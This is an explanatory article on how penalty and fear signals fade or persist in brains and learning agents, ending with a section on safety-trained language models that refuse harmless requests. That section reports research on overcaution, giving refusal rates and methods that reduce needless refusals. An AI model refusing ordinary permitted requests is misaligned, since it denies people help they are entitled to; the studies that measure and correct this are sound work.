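But a recording can't establish that a cell has this role, because the same steady activity could reflect a raw sensation, general arousal or the animal's movements. Researchers can sometimes rule out one of these. For example, the noise made rats run faster, but Goedhoop and colleagues found no correlation between a rat's speed and its dopamine level from trial to trial. To find out whether an animal learns from a signal, researchers would have to change the signal and see what the animal does. Hegedüs and colleagues artificially switched on the parvalbumin cells while mice were on one side of a box, and the mice didn't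 avoid that side, so activity that an unpleasant event evokes need not be unpleasant in itself.

It is even harder to show that a signal lasts because fading would be dangerous. A heat-detecting cell has to respond to every hot surface just to signal temperature, and it would respond just as steadily in an animal that never learned to avoid burns. To show a safety function, researchers would have to compare animals whose signal lasts with otherwise similar animals whose signal fades, and find that those whose signal fades are harmed more.

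### When people repeat a lie

In 2016, Neil Garrett and colleagues published the best-known evidence that a person's response to their own wrongdoing can fade. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) describes the experiment. Each participant saw a clear photograph of a jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse view, on how much money it contained. The partner was secretly working with the researchers. The participant earned more in some rounds if the partner guessed accurately, and in others if the partner guessed too high, sometimes at the partner's expense. Participants believed the partner didn't know about these incentives.

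The study included 55 people, 25 of whom did the task in a brain scanner. Over 60 rounds, participants' exaggerations grew when lying benefited them. Their lies averaged about £7 when the partner lost out, and about £13 when the partner gained too. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that benefited only the partner did not reliably grow.

Garrett and colleagues looked for a matching change in brain regions that earlier research had linked to emotion, mostly the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain. When lies benefited the participant at the partner's expense, these regions responded less to a lie of a given size later in the experiment. A larger drop in this response from one round to the next predicted a larger increase in the size of the next lie.

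The amygdala's sensitivity to the size of the lie fell, but its overall activity didn't. In the Affective Brain Lab's *Dishonesty Study*, a set of questions and answers about the experiment, the researchers call the belief that overall activity fell a common misunderstanding. Suppose a lie of £3 evokes 6 units of activity, or 2 units per pound. If a later lie of £6 also evokes 6 units, the response per pound has halved while the total is unchanged.

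The example also shows a reason to doubt the result. A brain region that didn't respond to lying would show the same halving, just because the lies got bigger. To check this, the researchers paired each person's brain activity with another person's lies and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. If the result came from some general property of brain activity, the mismatched pairs should have reproduced it, but they didn't. A separate analysis, which controlled for the passage of time and the size of the lie, also found that early lies evoked more activity than later lies of the same size.

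If the amygdala's response reflects guilt or unease, the fading of this penalty would directly affect behaviour. A lie that guilt once deterred would become worthwhile, even though it earned no more money than before.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the response fell because of repetition or because participants came to expect the feeling. People know when they are about to tell a deliberate lie, so there is no equivalent of the unannounced shock. Participants also received no feedback and expected no punishment, so any penalty was self-imposed. The response to a fine or a reprimand might not fade in the same way.

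Engelmann and Fehr think the link to emotion needs firmer evidence. They suggest measuring bodily arousal while people do the task, since it should fall along with the amygdala's response, and asking people whether they notice their standards slipping. The Affective Brain Lab likewise says the results can't identify which emotion was involved. It points to an older experiment in which students who took a drug that reduces arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. That supports the idea that arousal restrains dishonesty, but it doesn't show that repetition reduces arousal. The drop in the brain's response came before the larger lie, but that doesn't prove it caused the lie, since a growing willingness to take advantage of the partner could have caused both.

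The researchers had replicated the growth in lying a few times before they published, but they ran the scanner experiment only once. Later studies of behaviour alone have had mixed results. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 76 students to roll a virtual die in 20 rounds and write down the results, with higher numbers earning more. Half the students were told that one randomly chosen round would determine their pay, as in Garrett's experiment, and they lied more often as the rounds went on. The other half expected pay for every round, and their lying rose at first and then fell. Wu and colleagues fitted curves that had to start from zero, which builds in an early rise, but an analysis without those curves also found that the two groups changed differently.

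Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found no significant increase in lying. In one of their experiments, 46 people rolled dice at home and reported the results while holding strings of letters in memory. Lying did not increase significantly even in the part where a single random roll determined the bonus. The memory task may have interfered. Dice also limit the size of a lie, since someone who rolls a 4 can add only 2, whereas Garrett's participants could exaggerate by many pounds.

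The effect of the payment scheme is evidence against the idea that fading guilt alone makes lies grow. Both groups of students in Wu's experiment could get used to lying, yet lying kept increasing in only one. In two further experiments, Wu and colleagues paid everyone for every round and varied how satisfied people were with their pay. Lying kept increasing only among the dissatisfied. Guilt may have faded in both groups, with the satisfied people's weaker desire for more money offsetting the effect, but confirming that would require brain recordings from both groups.

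## What happens when an aversive signal is kept from fading

The recordings show which aversive signals fade. To learn what an animal gains or loses when they do, researchers have to stop a signal from fading and watch how the animal behaves. One team switched off a pathway in rats that weakens the signal from predicted shocks, and the rats became more afraid than a weak shock warranted. Another team stimulated dopamine neurons in mice whose response to an air puff normally declines, and the mice took longer to get used to the puff and learned less about a reward.

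### Removing the brake on predicted shocks

When a tone comes before every foot shock, a rat soon freezes at the tone. Researchers measure the memory's strength by the share of time the rat spends frozen. They think the memory forms in the lateral amygdala, where the shock acts as a teaching signal that strengthens the cells' response to the tone. After enough pairings, freezing levels off at a point that depends on the strength of the shock. Rescorla and Wagner's rule explains this plateau, since an expected shock produces no further learning, but it doesn't explain how the brain weakens the teaching signal.

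In 2017, Takaaki Ozawa, Joshua Johansen and colleagues published their discovery of a pathway that weakens the pain signal from an expected shock. Ozawa and Johansen describe it in *恐怖記憶の強さを制御するフィードバック機構* ("A feedback mechanism that controls the strength of fear memory"). Once a rat has learned that the tone predicts a shock, the tone activates the central amygdala. The central amygdala activates part of the periaqueductal grey, a region in the midbrain, which in turn activates part of the medulla, in the lower brainstem. This part of the medulla belongs to a system that suppresses pain signals in the spinal cord, so the tone can weaken the shock signal before it reaches the lateral amygdala.

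The researchers first trained rats thoroughly and recorded from cells in the lateral amygdala. Some cells responded less to a shock that followed the tone than to a shock alone. The researchers then used light to silence the central amygdala's nerve endings in the periaqueductal grey, only during the tone and shock. With these endings silenced, the same cells responded to the predicted shock about as strongly as to a shock alone.

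The next experiment tested whether this mattered for learning. The researchers trained rats on the first and third days and tested them with the tone alone on the second and fourth. Rats that received the same weak shock in both rounds of training froze no more on the second test than on the first. Rats that received a stronger shock in the second round froze more, so the first group had not reached the limit of how much a rat can freeze. When the researchers repeated the weak shock but silenced the pathway, freezing rose above the level it usually reaches with that shock.

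Two tests traced the extra fear to the lateral amygdala. A drug that suppressed this region prevented the rise in fear, and artificially activating the region during the shock caused the rise even when the pathway was working. Silencing only the cells that connect the periaqueductal grey to the medulla also raised fear above its usual limit. But silencing the pathway during a later test without shocks didn't change how much the rats froze. The pathway therefore limits how much a rat learns from a shock, but doesn't weaken the fear the rat already has.

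Fear stayed level during the second round of weak shocks. It should have fallen if the expected shock were simply having less and less effect, so that explanation is unlikely.

*Functional organization of the midbrain periaqueductal gray for regulating aversive memory formation* (Yeh, Ozawa and Johansen, 2021) proposes that the brake sets the strength of a memory in proportion to the harm. Suppose a weak shock counts as 2 and a strong one as 5, and each has its own warning tone. Under the ordinary rule, fear of the tones settles at 2 and 5, so the rat's memory reflects which shock is worse. If the error for the weak shock never shrank, fear of its tone would keep growing, as under the accumulating rule, and would eventually match fear of the strong shock's tone. Ozawa's rats had only one extra round of training without the brake, so we don't know whether their fear would have kept rising.

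The brake should matter little at the start of training, when the rat doesn't yet expect the shock. Yeh and colleagues silenced the same part of the periaqueductal grey during the shock in rats' first three tone-shock pairings. A day later, these 10 rats froze about as much as the two control groups (14 and 11 rats). This fits the theory, but the light used for silencing came on only 0.4 seconds before the shock, near the end of a 20-second tone, which may have been too late to release the brake. Silencing a neighbouring part of the periaqueductal grey did reduce fear, which suggests that it helps carry the teaching signal.

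The pathway limits fear learning by suppressing pain. Ozawa and Johansen cite evidence that prediction also limits learning about frightening events that don't hurt, so the brain must have other ways to limit it. They suggest that a failure to limit fear learning might contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder, in which fear is excessive and hard to unlearn, but they didn't test this.

### Keeping the response to an air puff high

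The second team studied dopamine in the tail of the striatum, where the response to harm shrinks once a mouse expects it. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes the experiment, which Ryota Tsuruga and colleagues published in *Communications Biology* in 2026. The mice smelled three odours, the first followed by water, the second by an air puff and the third by nothing. Blinking at an odour showed that a mouse expected the puff, and licking showed that it expected water.

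The mice learned to blink at the odour paired with the puff, then gradually blinked less. Licking for water developed later, as they got used to the puff. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to the puff and its odour at first, but both responses declined with repetition.

To test whether the decline in dopamine caused the change in behaviour, the researchers used light to stimulate the neurons that supply this dopamine. The stimulated mice were slower to adapt to the puff and less effective at seeking the water. According to the university, defending against a threat and learning about a reward compete for attention, and falling dopamine lets the mouse shift from the threat to the reward.

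An earlier version of the paper, *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, reports 7 stimulated mice and 11 controls. The researchers calculated how each mouse's dopamine response to the puff changed from the second day to the fifth. The response fell reliably in the controls (p = 0.005) but not in the stimulated mice (p = 0.24). A real decline could easily go undetected in a sample of seven, so this isn't quite evidence that the groups differed.

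Stimulation seems to have prolonged the response to the puff itself more than the response to the odour that predicted it. The two groups' responses to the odour didn't differ significantly on the first day (p = 0.21) or over the next four (p = 0.18). Over the last three days, the stimulated mice's response tended to decline less, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.089).

The link between dopamine and blinking was also weak. Mice closed their eyes more when the odour evoked more dopamine, but the correlation was only 0.19, so dopamine accounted for about 4% of the variation in blinking. The reward learning that stimulation disrupted was modest to begin with. In the later sessions, eight mice observed under normal conditions licked more after the water odour than after the puff odour (p = 0.045), but not significantly more than after the neutral odour (p = 0.074).

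We can compare the two experiments only so far, because Ozawa and colleagues removed a cause of the fading, while Tsuruga and colleagues left the cause in place and added activity. The extra dopamine may have made the puff seem more threatening than it did on the first day, instead of just keeping the threat from fading.

### When the unpleasant event depends on a choice

Tsuruga's mice received the puff whatever they did, but mice in an earlier study by Menegas and colleagues (2018) could avoid it. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), who worked on the earlier study, describe it in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, then chose the left or right port to get water. When one side also delivered an air puff or a bitter taste, or gave less water, normal mice chose the other side more often.

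Menegas and colleagues then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum. These neurons normally respond to puffs and loud sounds but not to bitter tastes or missing rewards. Without them, the mice no longer avoided the side with the puff, but they still avoided the sides with the bitter taste and the smaller reward.

Stimulating the neurons had the opposite effect. When mice received a brief burst of stimulation along with their water on one side, they began to favour the other side. Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018), in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, conclude that the stimulation is enough to act as a punishment. Since the light drove the nerve endings directly, the mouse's expectations probably couldn't weaken the signal much. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a persistent penalty for a chosen action. But the choice did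 no harm, and the researchers didn't compare the signal with one allowed to fade.

The same neurons also help maintain caution towards unfamiliar objects. Normal mice approached a new object and quickly retreated, and often kept doing this for more than ten minutes. Mice without the neurons behaved the same way at first but soon stayed near the object longer on each visit. Stimulating the neurons restored the short visits even when the object was familiar, and the visits stayed short after the stimulation stopped.

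This may seem to conflict with a 2024 conference abstract in which Zafiri and colleagues reported that these neurons are needed specifically while a mouse acquires a fear. If so, the signal could fade after learning without any loss of caution. The difference may be that a mouse can remember a shock but had no bad outcome to remember from the new object, so its caution towards the object may have needed repeated support.

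### The monster task

*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which avoiding a threat meant giving up a reward. Thirsty mice left a shelter to drink from a spout 40 centimetres away. A "monster", a dinosaur mask 18 centimetres tall, stood at the far end of the box. When a mouse got within 10 centimetres of the spout, the mask lunged back and forth with a 120-decibel roar until the mouse went back to its shelter, but it never hurt the mice.

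All 24 mice set off the monster on their first encounter, and most fled without drinking. During the first day they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. Over three days they reached the water more often, but they still returned to the shelter faster than when the monster was absent. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice had learned to overcome the threat without fully unlearning it.

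The dopamine response to the monster's charge also shrank over repeated sessions in 19 mice, although the mice remained somewhat cautious. The researchers suggest that the charge had become easier to predict and that the mice had learned it was harmless.

Destroying the dopamine neurons let mice reach the water from their first encounter with the monster onward. Over three days, six of these mice avoided the monster less than six controls did (p = 0.022), and they didn't learn to turn back in advance. They still hurried home as quickly as the controls, so they had evidently noticed it. When the monster was absent, the two groups collected water equally well.

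Raising dopamine made mice more cautious. The researchers gave six mice a drug that slows the removal of dopamine and tested them with a monster only 3 centimetres tall. Most untreated mice ignored this monster long enough to drink, but the treated mice avoided it more often than six controls did (p = 0.014). In another test, mice met the large monster on the first day and received the drug only before later encounters. They took longer than controls to overcome the threat.

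A related experiment shows how extra dopamine might have a lasting effect. Mice saw a flashing light and heard a wolf's howl on two days. Cells with a dopamine receptor called D1 in the tail of the striatum normally responded less on the second day. In six mice, the researchers stimulated dopamine nerve endings during some of the first day's trials. The D1 cells' response didn't fall significantly in these mice, comparing only trials without stimulation. Removing the D1 cells in other mice made them avoid the monster less, so a lasting response in these cells could plausibly keep an animal cautious.

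Another set of cells, which carry the D2 receptor, helped mice overcome the threat. Mice without these cells avoided the monster normally on the first day, but their avoidance didn't decline over the next two. The usual decline therefore depends on these cells as well as on any weakening of the threat signal.

Avoidance also depends on the reward system. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local*, removed the dopamine supply to the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The mice became worse at pursuing distant water and at avoiding the monster. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked how fast a mouse was moving towards its current goal, whether water or shelter, while dopamine in the tail tracked how close the monster was and which way the mouse was facing. An animal may need to pursue safety as well as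 detect danger, so a strong threat signal may not be enough on its own.

### Avoidable and unavoidable harm

Whether fading is useful depends on what the agent can do about the harm. If the warehouse robot loses 2 points to a rough floor whatever it does, it can stop counting that loss without changing which action is best. A penalty for hitting a worker applies only to the harmful action, so it can't safely fade in the same way.

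The table sorts the experiments by whether the animal could avoid the event and whether avoiding it was worthwhile.

| Experiment | Change to the signal | Avoidable? | Was avoiding it worthwhile? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock after a tone (Ozawa and colleagues) | Kept from fading | No | – | Fear above its ceiling |
| Puff after an odour (Tsuruga and colleagues) | Kept from fading | No | – | Slower adaptation, poorer reward learning |
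| Puff on one side (Menegas and colleagues) | Removed | Yes | Yes | No avoidance of the puff |
| Monster (Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues) | Removed | Yes | No | Less avoidance, more water |
| Monster (Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues) | Raised | Yes | No | More avoidance, slower to overcome the threat |

The extra caution was wasteful in the monster task because the monster was harmless, but it could have saved a mouse's life if the monster had been a real predator. In Tsuruga's experiment, the puff was mild and continuing to blink couldn't stop it, so getting used to it was the right response. None of the experiments kept a signal from fading when the event was harmful and the animal could avoid it, which is the case that matters for a penalty.

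The brain may also handle avoidable and unavoidable events differently. Northwestern University's *How dopamine helps us learn to avoid bad outcomes* (2025) describes a study that tracked dopamine in two brain areas as animals went from novices to experts at avoiding something unpleasant. The two areas responded differently to bad experiences, and the university says this difference helps the brain adapt to whether a situation is predictable or controllable. So a signal that fades during an unavoidable puff might not fade in the same way if the animal could prevent the puff.

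For designing artificial agents, it also matters which quantity the researchers kept from fading. Ozawa and colleagues restored a teaching signal that prediction normally reduces, which is close to making the prediction error persist. Their result is a good reason not to make an agent's prediction error persist, because the agent would come to exaggerate small harms. It isn't evidence against counting the full penalty in the reward, since an ordinary learner's prediction error can go to zero while the reward still includes the full penalty. Tsuruga's result is harder to classify, because dopamine in the tail of the striatum may reflect both how surprising the puff is and how threatening it seems.

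The loss of reward learning might not carry over to artificial agents either. If it happened because mice have limited attention, an agent that stores a separate value for every action wouldn't have the same problem. An agent with a neural network might have it, because the same network learns about both rewards and penalties. The constrained version of GRPO has a similar trade-off, since putting more weight on violations leaves less weight on the task.

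A more direct test would give mice two levers, one that delivers food and another that delivers more food and a shock. In half of the mice, the researchers would use stimulation to keep the response to the shock from fading. They would then switch off the shocks and the stimulation and measure how long each group avoided the second lever. They would also have to check whether the stimulated mice stopped pressing the safe lever. Even then, the shock would hurt the mouse that pressed the lever, whereas the warehouse robot's penalty is for hurting someone else.

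## How lasting penalties shape caution

An agent that learns to avoid a harmful action also stops receiving the penalty for it, so it learns nothing more from even a penalty that never fades while it stays away. Whether it remains careful depends on what it has retained, and its caution can outlast the danger or disappear while the danger is still there.

### Dogs that kept jumping

In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported an experiment on dogs that had learned to jump a barrier when a signal warned of a strong shock. The researchers then stopped the shocks, but the dogs kept jumping for 200 more trials, and they jumped sooner over time.

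An ordinary value learner would also keep avoiding the penalized action, because it updates its value estimates only for actions it tries. Its estimate for that action would stay low even if the designer removed the penalty.

This doesn't fully explain the dogs' behavior. They met the warning signal on every trial and no shock followed, so their fear of it should have faded. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, it might not. Suppose the signal predicts −5 and the dog has learned that jumping cancels this, which gives the jump a value of +5. The combined prediction is 0 and no shock follows, so the error is 0 and neither value changes.

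Psychologists call a cue that cancels an expected outcome an inhibitor. Connor and Trappenberg (2013), in *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation*, note that an inhibitor keeps its effect even when an animal repeatedly encounters it without consequence. They also show that learners with a single scale for good and bad give inhibitors the wrong value. If a cue is valued at +5 because it cancels a shock, the learner treats it as a reward of 5 when it appears alone. They reduced this error by predicting reward and punishment separately, allowing neither prediction to fall below zero, and then subtracting one from the other, which gives the cue a value of zero on its own.

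### Networks that forget

Neural networks that have learned to avoid a danger can stop avoiding it even though the danger hasn't changed. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), using a game called Adventure Seeker. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but it dies if it goes over the edge at the top. A deep Q-network, which is a neural network that estimates the value of each action, quickly learned to turn back before the edge. As training continued, it began to move uphill every time and died again.

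Whether a learner's caution persists as the dogs' did depends partly on how it stores values. A table keeps the harmful action's value in its own cell, where updates to other values don't change it. A network calculates every value from the same weights, so adjusting them for a safe situation can also change its estimates for dangerous ones. The network trains on recent experiences, and fewer of these include a disaster as the agent becomes more careful. Eventually the training data contains no disasters to keep the dangerous action's value low.

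According to Lipton and colleagues, a larger penalty doesn't keep an agent cautious, because the network stops learning from the penalty once the disasters have left its store of past experiences. Keeping every experience forever wouldn't be enough either, since disasters would make up an ever smaller share of the total.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. It trains on two separate stores. One holds the situations that came shortly before a disaster, the other holds safe situations, and each supplies half of the training examples however rare disasters have become. The agent then learns towards

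reward + value of the next situation − λ × estimated probability of disaster

where λ sets the strength of the fear. The disaster need not happen again for this penalty to apply.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, agents needed to fear situations up to 20 steps before the pole fell. With a range of 5 steps, the fear often came too late to correct the cart's course. Sampling disasters more often for the ordinary network didn't help, so the improvement seems to depend on marking the approach to danger as well as remembering the disaster.

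Results on Atari video games were less uniform. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three games that Lipton and colleagues tried, but in *Seaquest* the agents lost lives about as often as they did without it. Agents still weigh a remembered danger against reward, and these agents may have traded lives for points.

The fear can also lower an agent's reward if it covers places that a good agent needs to visit. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger zones, an accurate fear network reduces average reward by at most λ × ε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the bound rises to 0.4.

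Forgetting remains a problem for newer methods. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, one task after another, without tipping a mug of coffee that stood in the way. When the task changed from the tap to the button, a constrained learner tipped the mug much more often, although the rule about the mug was the same. Violations rose again when the button task returned.

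Safe EWC avoided the jump. It subtracts five times the harm from the reward and resists changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. But it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for the constrained learner. Protecting the weights probably didn't cause the low completion rate, because a learner with the same protection but no safety penalty succeeded on 88%. Two constrained learners without this protection succeeded on only 12% and 1%, so the main difficulty was satisfying the safety rule while doing the task.

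Another experiment in the same paper tested where to put the penalty. A simulated running robot had to stay below a speed limit. With the penalty in the reward, the average total of violations was 393. With the penalty added directly to the quantity that training minimises, it was 6,423, exactly the same as with no safety penalty. A likely reason is that the recorded harm was a fixed number at that point in the calculation. Adding a fixed number to a total doesn't change which adjustments would lower it, so including the penalty in every update had no effect on what the network learned.

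With both of these methods, the agent learns about harm by causing some. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead gave an agent a few stored examples of dangerous sequences. The agent received an internal penalty whenever its recent experience resembled one of them. It learned to avoid deadly situations in a simulated environment where dying ended the run without any penalty. But when the researchers changed the threshold at which fear became active, some agents behaved in ways that resembled an anxiety disorder.

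### A separate fear memory in people

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, asked whether a separate memory of pain helps an agent that is still exploring. Their agent has an ordinary learner that combines rewards and punishments, plus a fear learner that records only punishments. The fear learner favours withdrawal, an automatic response like pulling a hand away from a stove. The agent scores each action as

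(1 − ω) × ordinary value + ω × expected punishment

where the second term applies only to withdrawal, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the influence of fear. The agent usually takes the action with the higher score.

Suppose the gain from the harmful action rises to 7, so that it nets 2 after the penalty of 5, while the safe action is worth 1 and counts as withdrawal. An ordinary learner chooses the harmful action. But if the fear memory stands at 5 and ω is 0.5, the harmful action scores 1 and the safe action scores 3. The safe action scores higher whenever ω is above about 0.17. The penalty stays in the fear memory even when a large reward outweighs it in the ordinary value.

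This works only if the gain and the penalty arrive separately. The fear learner counts only rewards below zero as punishment, so if the two arrive together as a single reward of 2, it records no punishment.

In the main version of the model, ω depends on uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, whether good or bad, and sets ω in proportion to that average. Fear therefore has the most influence when outcomes are surprising and less once the agent knows what to expect.

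Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent had to find a goal worth 1 and could cross painful squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. About one move in ten went astray. With ω fixed at 0.5, agents suffered less pain over 1,000 attempts than agents without fear, but they took more steps. With ω fixed at 0.9, agents avoided so much that they often failed to find the goal, and they suffered more pain and took more steps than agents without fear. Agents with a flexible ω suffered almost as little pain as those at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Their ω settled at 0.42 because the occasional stray move maintained some uncertainty.

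The researchers searched for the best settings of the flexible rule in each grid, so they claim only that some settings ease the trade-off.

In a T-shaped maze, fixed fear made agents less likely to choose the better arm. The left arm held a reward of 0.1, and the right arm held a reward of 1 behind squares that carried a penalty of at least 0.5 to cross. The right arm was slightly better after allowing for the delay. Agents without fear chose the two arms about equally often. The stronger the fear, the less often agents went right, and the less the value of the large reward spread to the squares leading up to it. The mice also learned less about a reward when researchers kept their response to an air puff from fading, though limited attention may have been the cause.

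To look for flexible fear in people, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 volunteers meet jellyfish of four colours in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a volunteer either touched the jellyfish or pulled their hand back, and then sometimes received a painful electric shock. For two of the colours, the right choice prevented the shock 80% of the time throughout the experiment. For the other two, the shock came half the time regardless of choice in the first half of the experiment, but choices affected it in the second half.

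Volunteers received an average of 89 shocks. Random choices would have led to about 120, and perfect choices from the start to about 66 if each colour appeared equally often. Simple measures of their choices and reaction times showed no significant bias towards withdrawal, so the evidence for flexible fear comes from fitting models to the data. A model whose ω tracked uncertainty predicted choices better than one with a fixed ω, and it also did better when the models had to predict reaction times as well. Adding a general tendency to touch the jellyfish produced the largest improvement.

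Uncertainty only ever fell during the experiment, so anything else that declined with time, such as nervousness about the equipment, could look like flexible fear. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half. They add that an ordinary learner more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly without a separate fear system.

For a designer, the flexible rule has a more serious drawback. If harm always follows the action, the agent learns to predict it, so its prediction errors shrink and ω falls. In the example with a gain of 7, the agent returns to the harmful action once ω drops below 0.17. That makes sense for an animal deciding whether some food is worth a known amount of pain, but if the penalty represents an injury to a worker, the agent has learned to accept the injury because it was predictable.

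The fear memory isn't permanent either. Visits without punishment weaken it, just as an ordinary learner's value estimate recovers when a penalty stops. Mahajan and colleagues call it "un-erasable" because rewards can't cancel it.

### MaxPain

An earlier design, MaxPain, makes the punishment learner more pessimistic. As Wang and Uchibe (2026) describe it in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, one learner receives only positive rewards and estimates the most the agent could gain, while the other receives only negative rewards and estimates the most the agent could suffer, as if seeking pain. The agent then steers away from whatever the second learner would choose.

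In the grid with a cliff, the squares along the edge had high values once the agent stopped falling. MaxPain's punishment learner instead assumes the worst move from every square. With a penalty of 100 for falling and a discount factor of 0.9, a square at the edge has a value of −100, the next square in has −90, and the one after that has −81, ignoring the small penalty for each step. These values don't rise as the agent learns to walk safely, because they don't depend on how well it walks.

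A warehouse robot that learns from lasting penalties would keep treating the space around a worker as dangerous even after years without a collision. This could prevent accidents, but a robot that has to hand objects to people would treat most of its workspace as dangerous.

Keeping a punishment learner doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. MaxPain's successors choose actions by mixing the policies of a reward learner and a punishment learner in fixed or adjustable shares. If the reward learner has an 80% share and always picks the harmful action, the agent takes that action 80% of the time, even if the punishment learner never picks it.

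Wang and Uchibe let each learner influence the other before the mixing. The reward learner multiplies its preference for each action by the probability that the pain-avoiding policy gives that action. For example, if the reward learner assigns a value of 3 to the harmful action and 1 to the safe one, with the formula's sensitivity set to 1, it would choose harm 88% of the time without the other learner's influence. If the pain-avoiding policy gives the harmful action a probability of 1%, the chance of harm falls to about 7%. In grid worlds and simulated robot navigation, the coupled version behaved more safely and learned more steadily than the uncoupled one, and did comparably well on the task.

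### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, hot or cold. Jerker Denrell and James March named the hot stove effect after this in 2001. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) explains that the effect occurs because learners who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while those who underestimate it stay away and never find out.

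Suppose 100 robots try a new route that yields 3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The 50 that get −1 never use the route again. The 50 that get 3 try it once more, leaving 25 with an average of 3 and 25 with an average of 1. The average estimate across all 100 robots is 0.5, half the true value, even though every robot judged its own experiences correctly.

Denrell proves that the bias remains when learners merely choose a disappointing option less often. If the disappointed robots try the route one more time and the others three more times, the average estimate is 0.75. He also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability underestimate an option in this way.

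A robot that stops trying too early will be too pessimistic even if it counts every penalty accurately, so the size of the penalty doesn't cause this error. Worst-case learning makes the error permanent. More exploration would correct the estimate, but when the feared outcome is an injury, each attempt risks causing one.

People may also stay too cautious after an injury, because someone who avoids moving a painful back can't discover that it has healed. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) develops a mathematical model in which pain becomes chronic because the person lacks this information. The model also explains why people prod an injury even though it hurts, since they learn something about its condition from the pain.

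### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests can also make it too cautious, so that it refuses harmless requests that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced some of this to harmless wording in the training examples. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the request can come to associate those phrases with refusal. The researchers rewrote the harmful training requests to remove only the harm. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests, and 100% after the researchers trained it only on refusals. The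 retrained model refused fewer when they reworded the requests to be less like the originals.

Developers usually include harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, in the training. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples of this kind with 248 that they made from the harmful requests.

| Llama 3 without restrictions | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
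|---|---|---|---|
| Refused school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused database questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused harmless requests that look harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Complied with harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented most of the unnecessary refusals but led to a few more harmful answers. They gave the model the information the cat lacked, that some things resembling a hot stove are safe to touch. The comparison is loose, because the model learned by imitating refusals someone else had written, not by receiving penalties or choosing what to avoid.

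Correct examples don't always suffice to prevent unnecessary refusals. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that harmful examples all push a network's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. On harmless requests that look harmful, these pushes favour refusal more than the correct answer. Their method removes the part of what the model learns from such requests that lies along those shared directions. It also trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. The method reduced unnecessary refusals up to 14% better than the next-best method and did slightly better on safety.

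A model that wrongly refuses a request may also retain the ability to answer it. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that in such cases words that would begin a helpful answer are still among the likely next words. They compared each model's predictions with and without an instruction to be extremely safe, and used the difference to adjust its choice of words. Without further training, this cut refusals of harmless requests by an average of 10.35%, while refusals of malicious requests rose by 0.13%.

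Safer models don't necessarily refuse more harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.2% of harmful ones.

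Similar differences appear between training methods. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) tested models on 1,000 harmless requests selected because models tend to refuse them. The original model refused 53% of them, compared with 66% after one kind of safety training and 99% after another. The two trained models resisted harmful requests about equally well.

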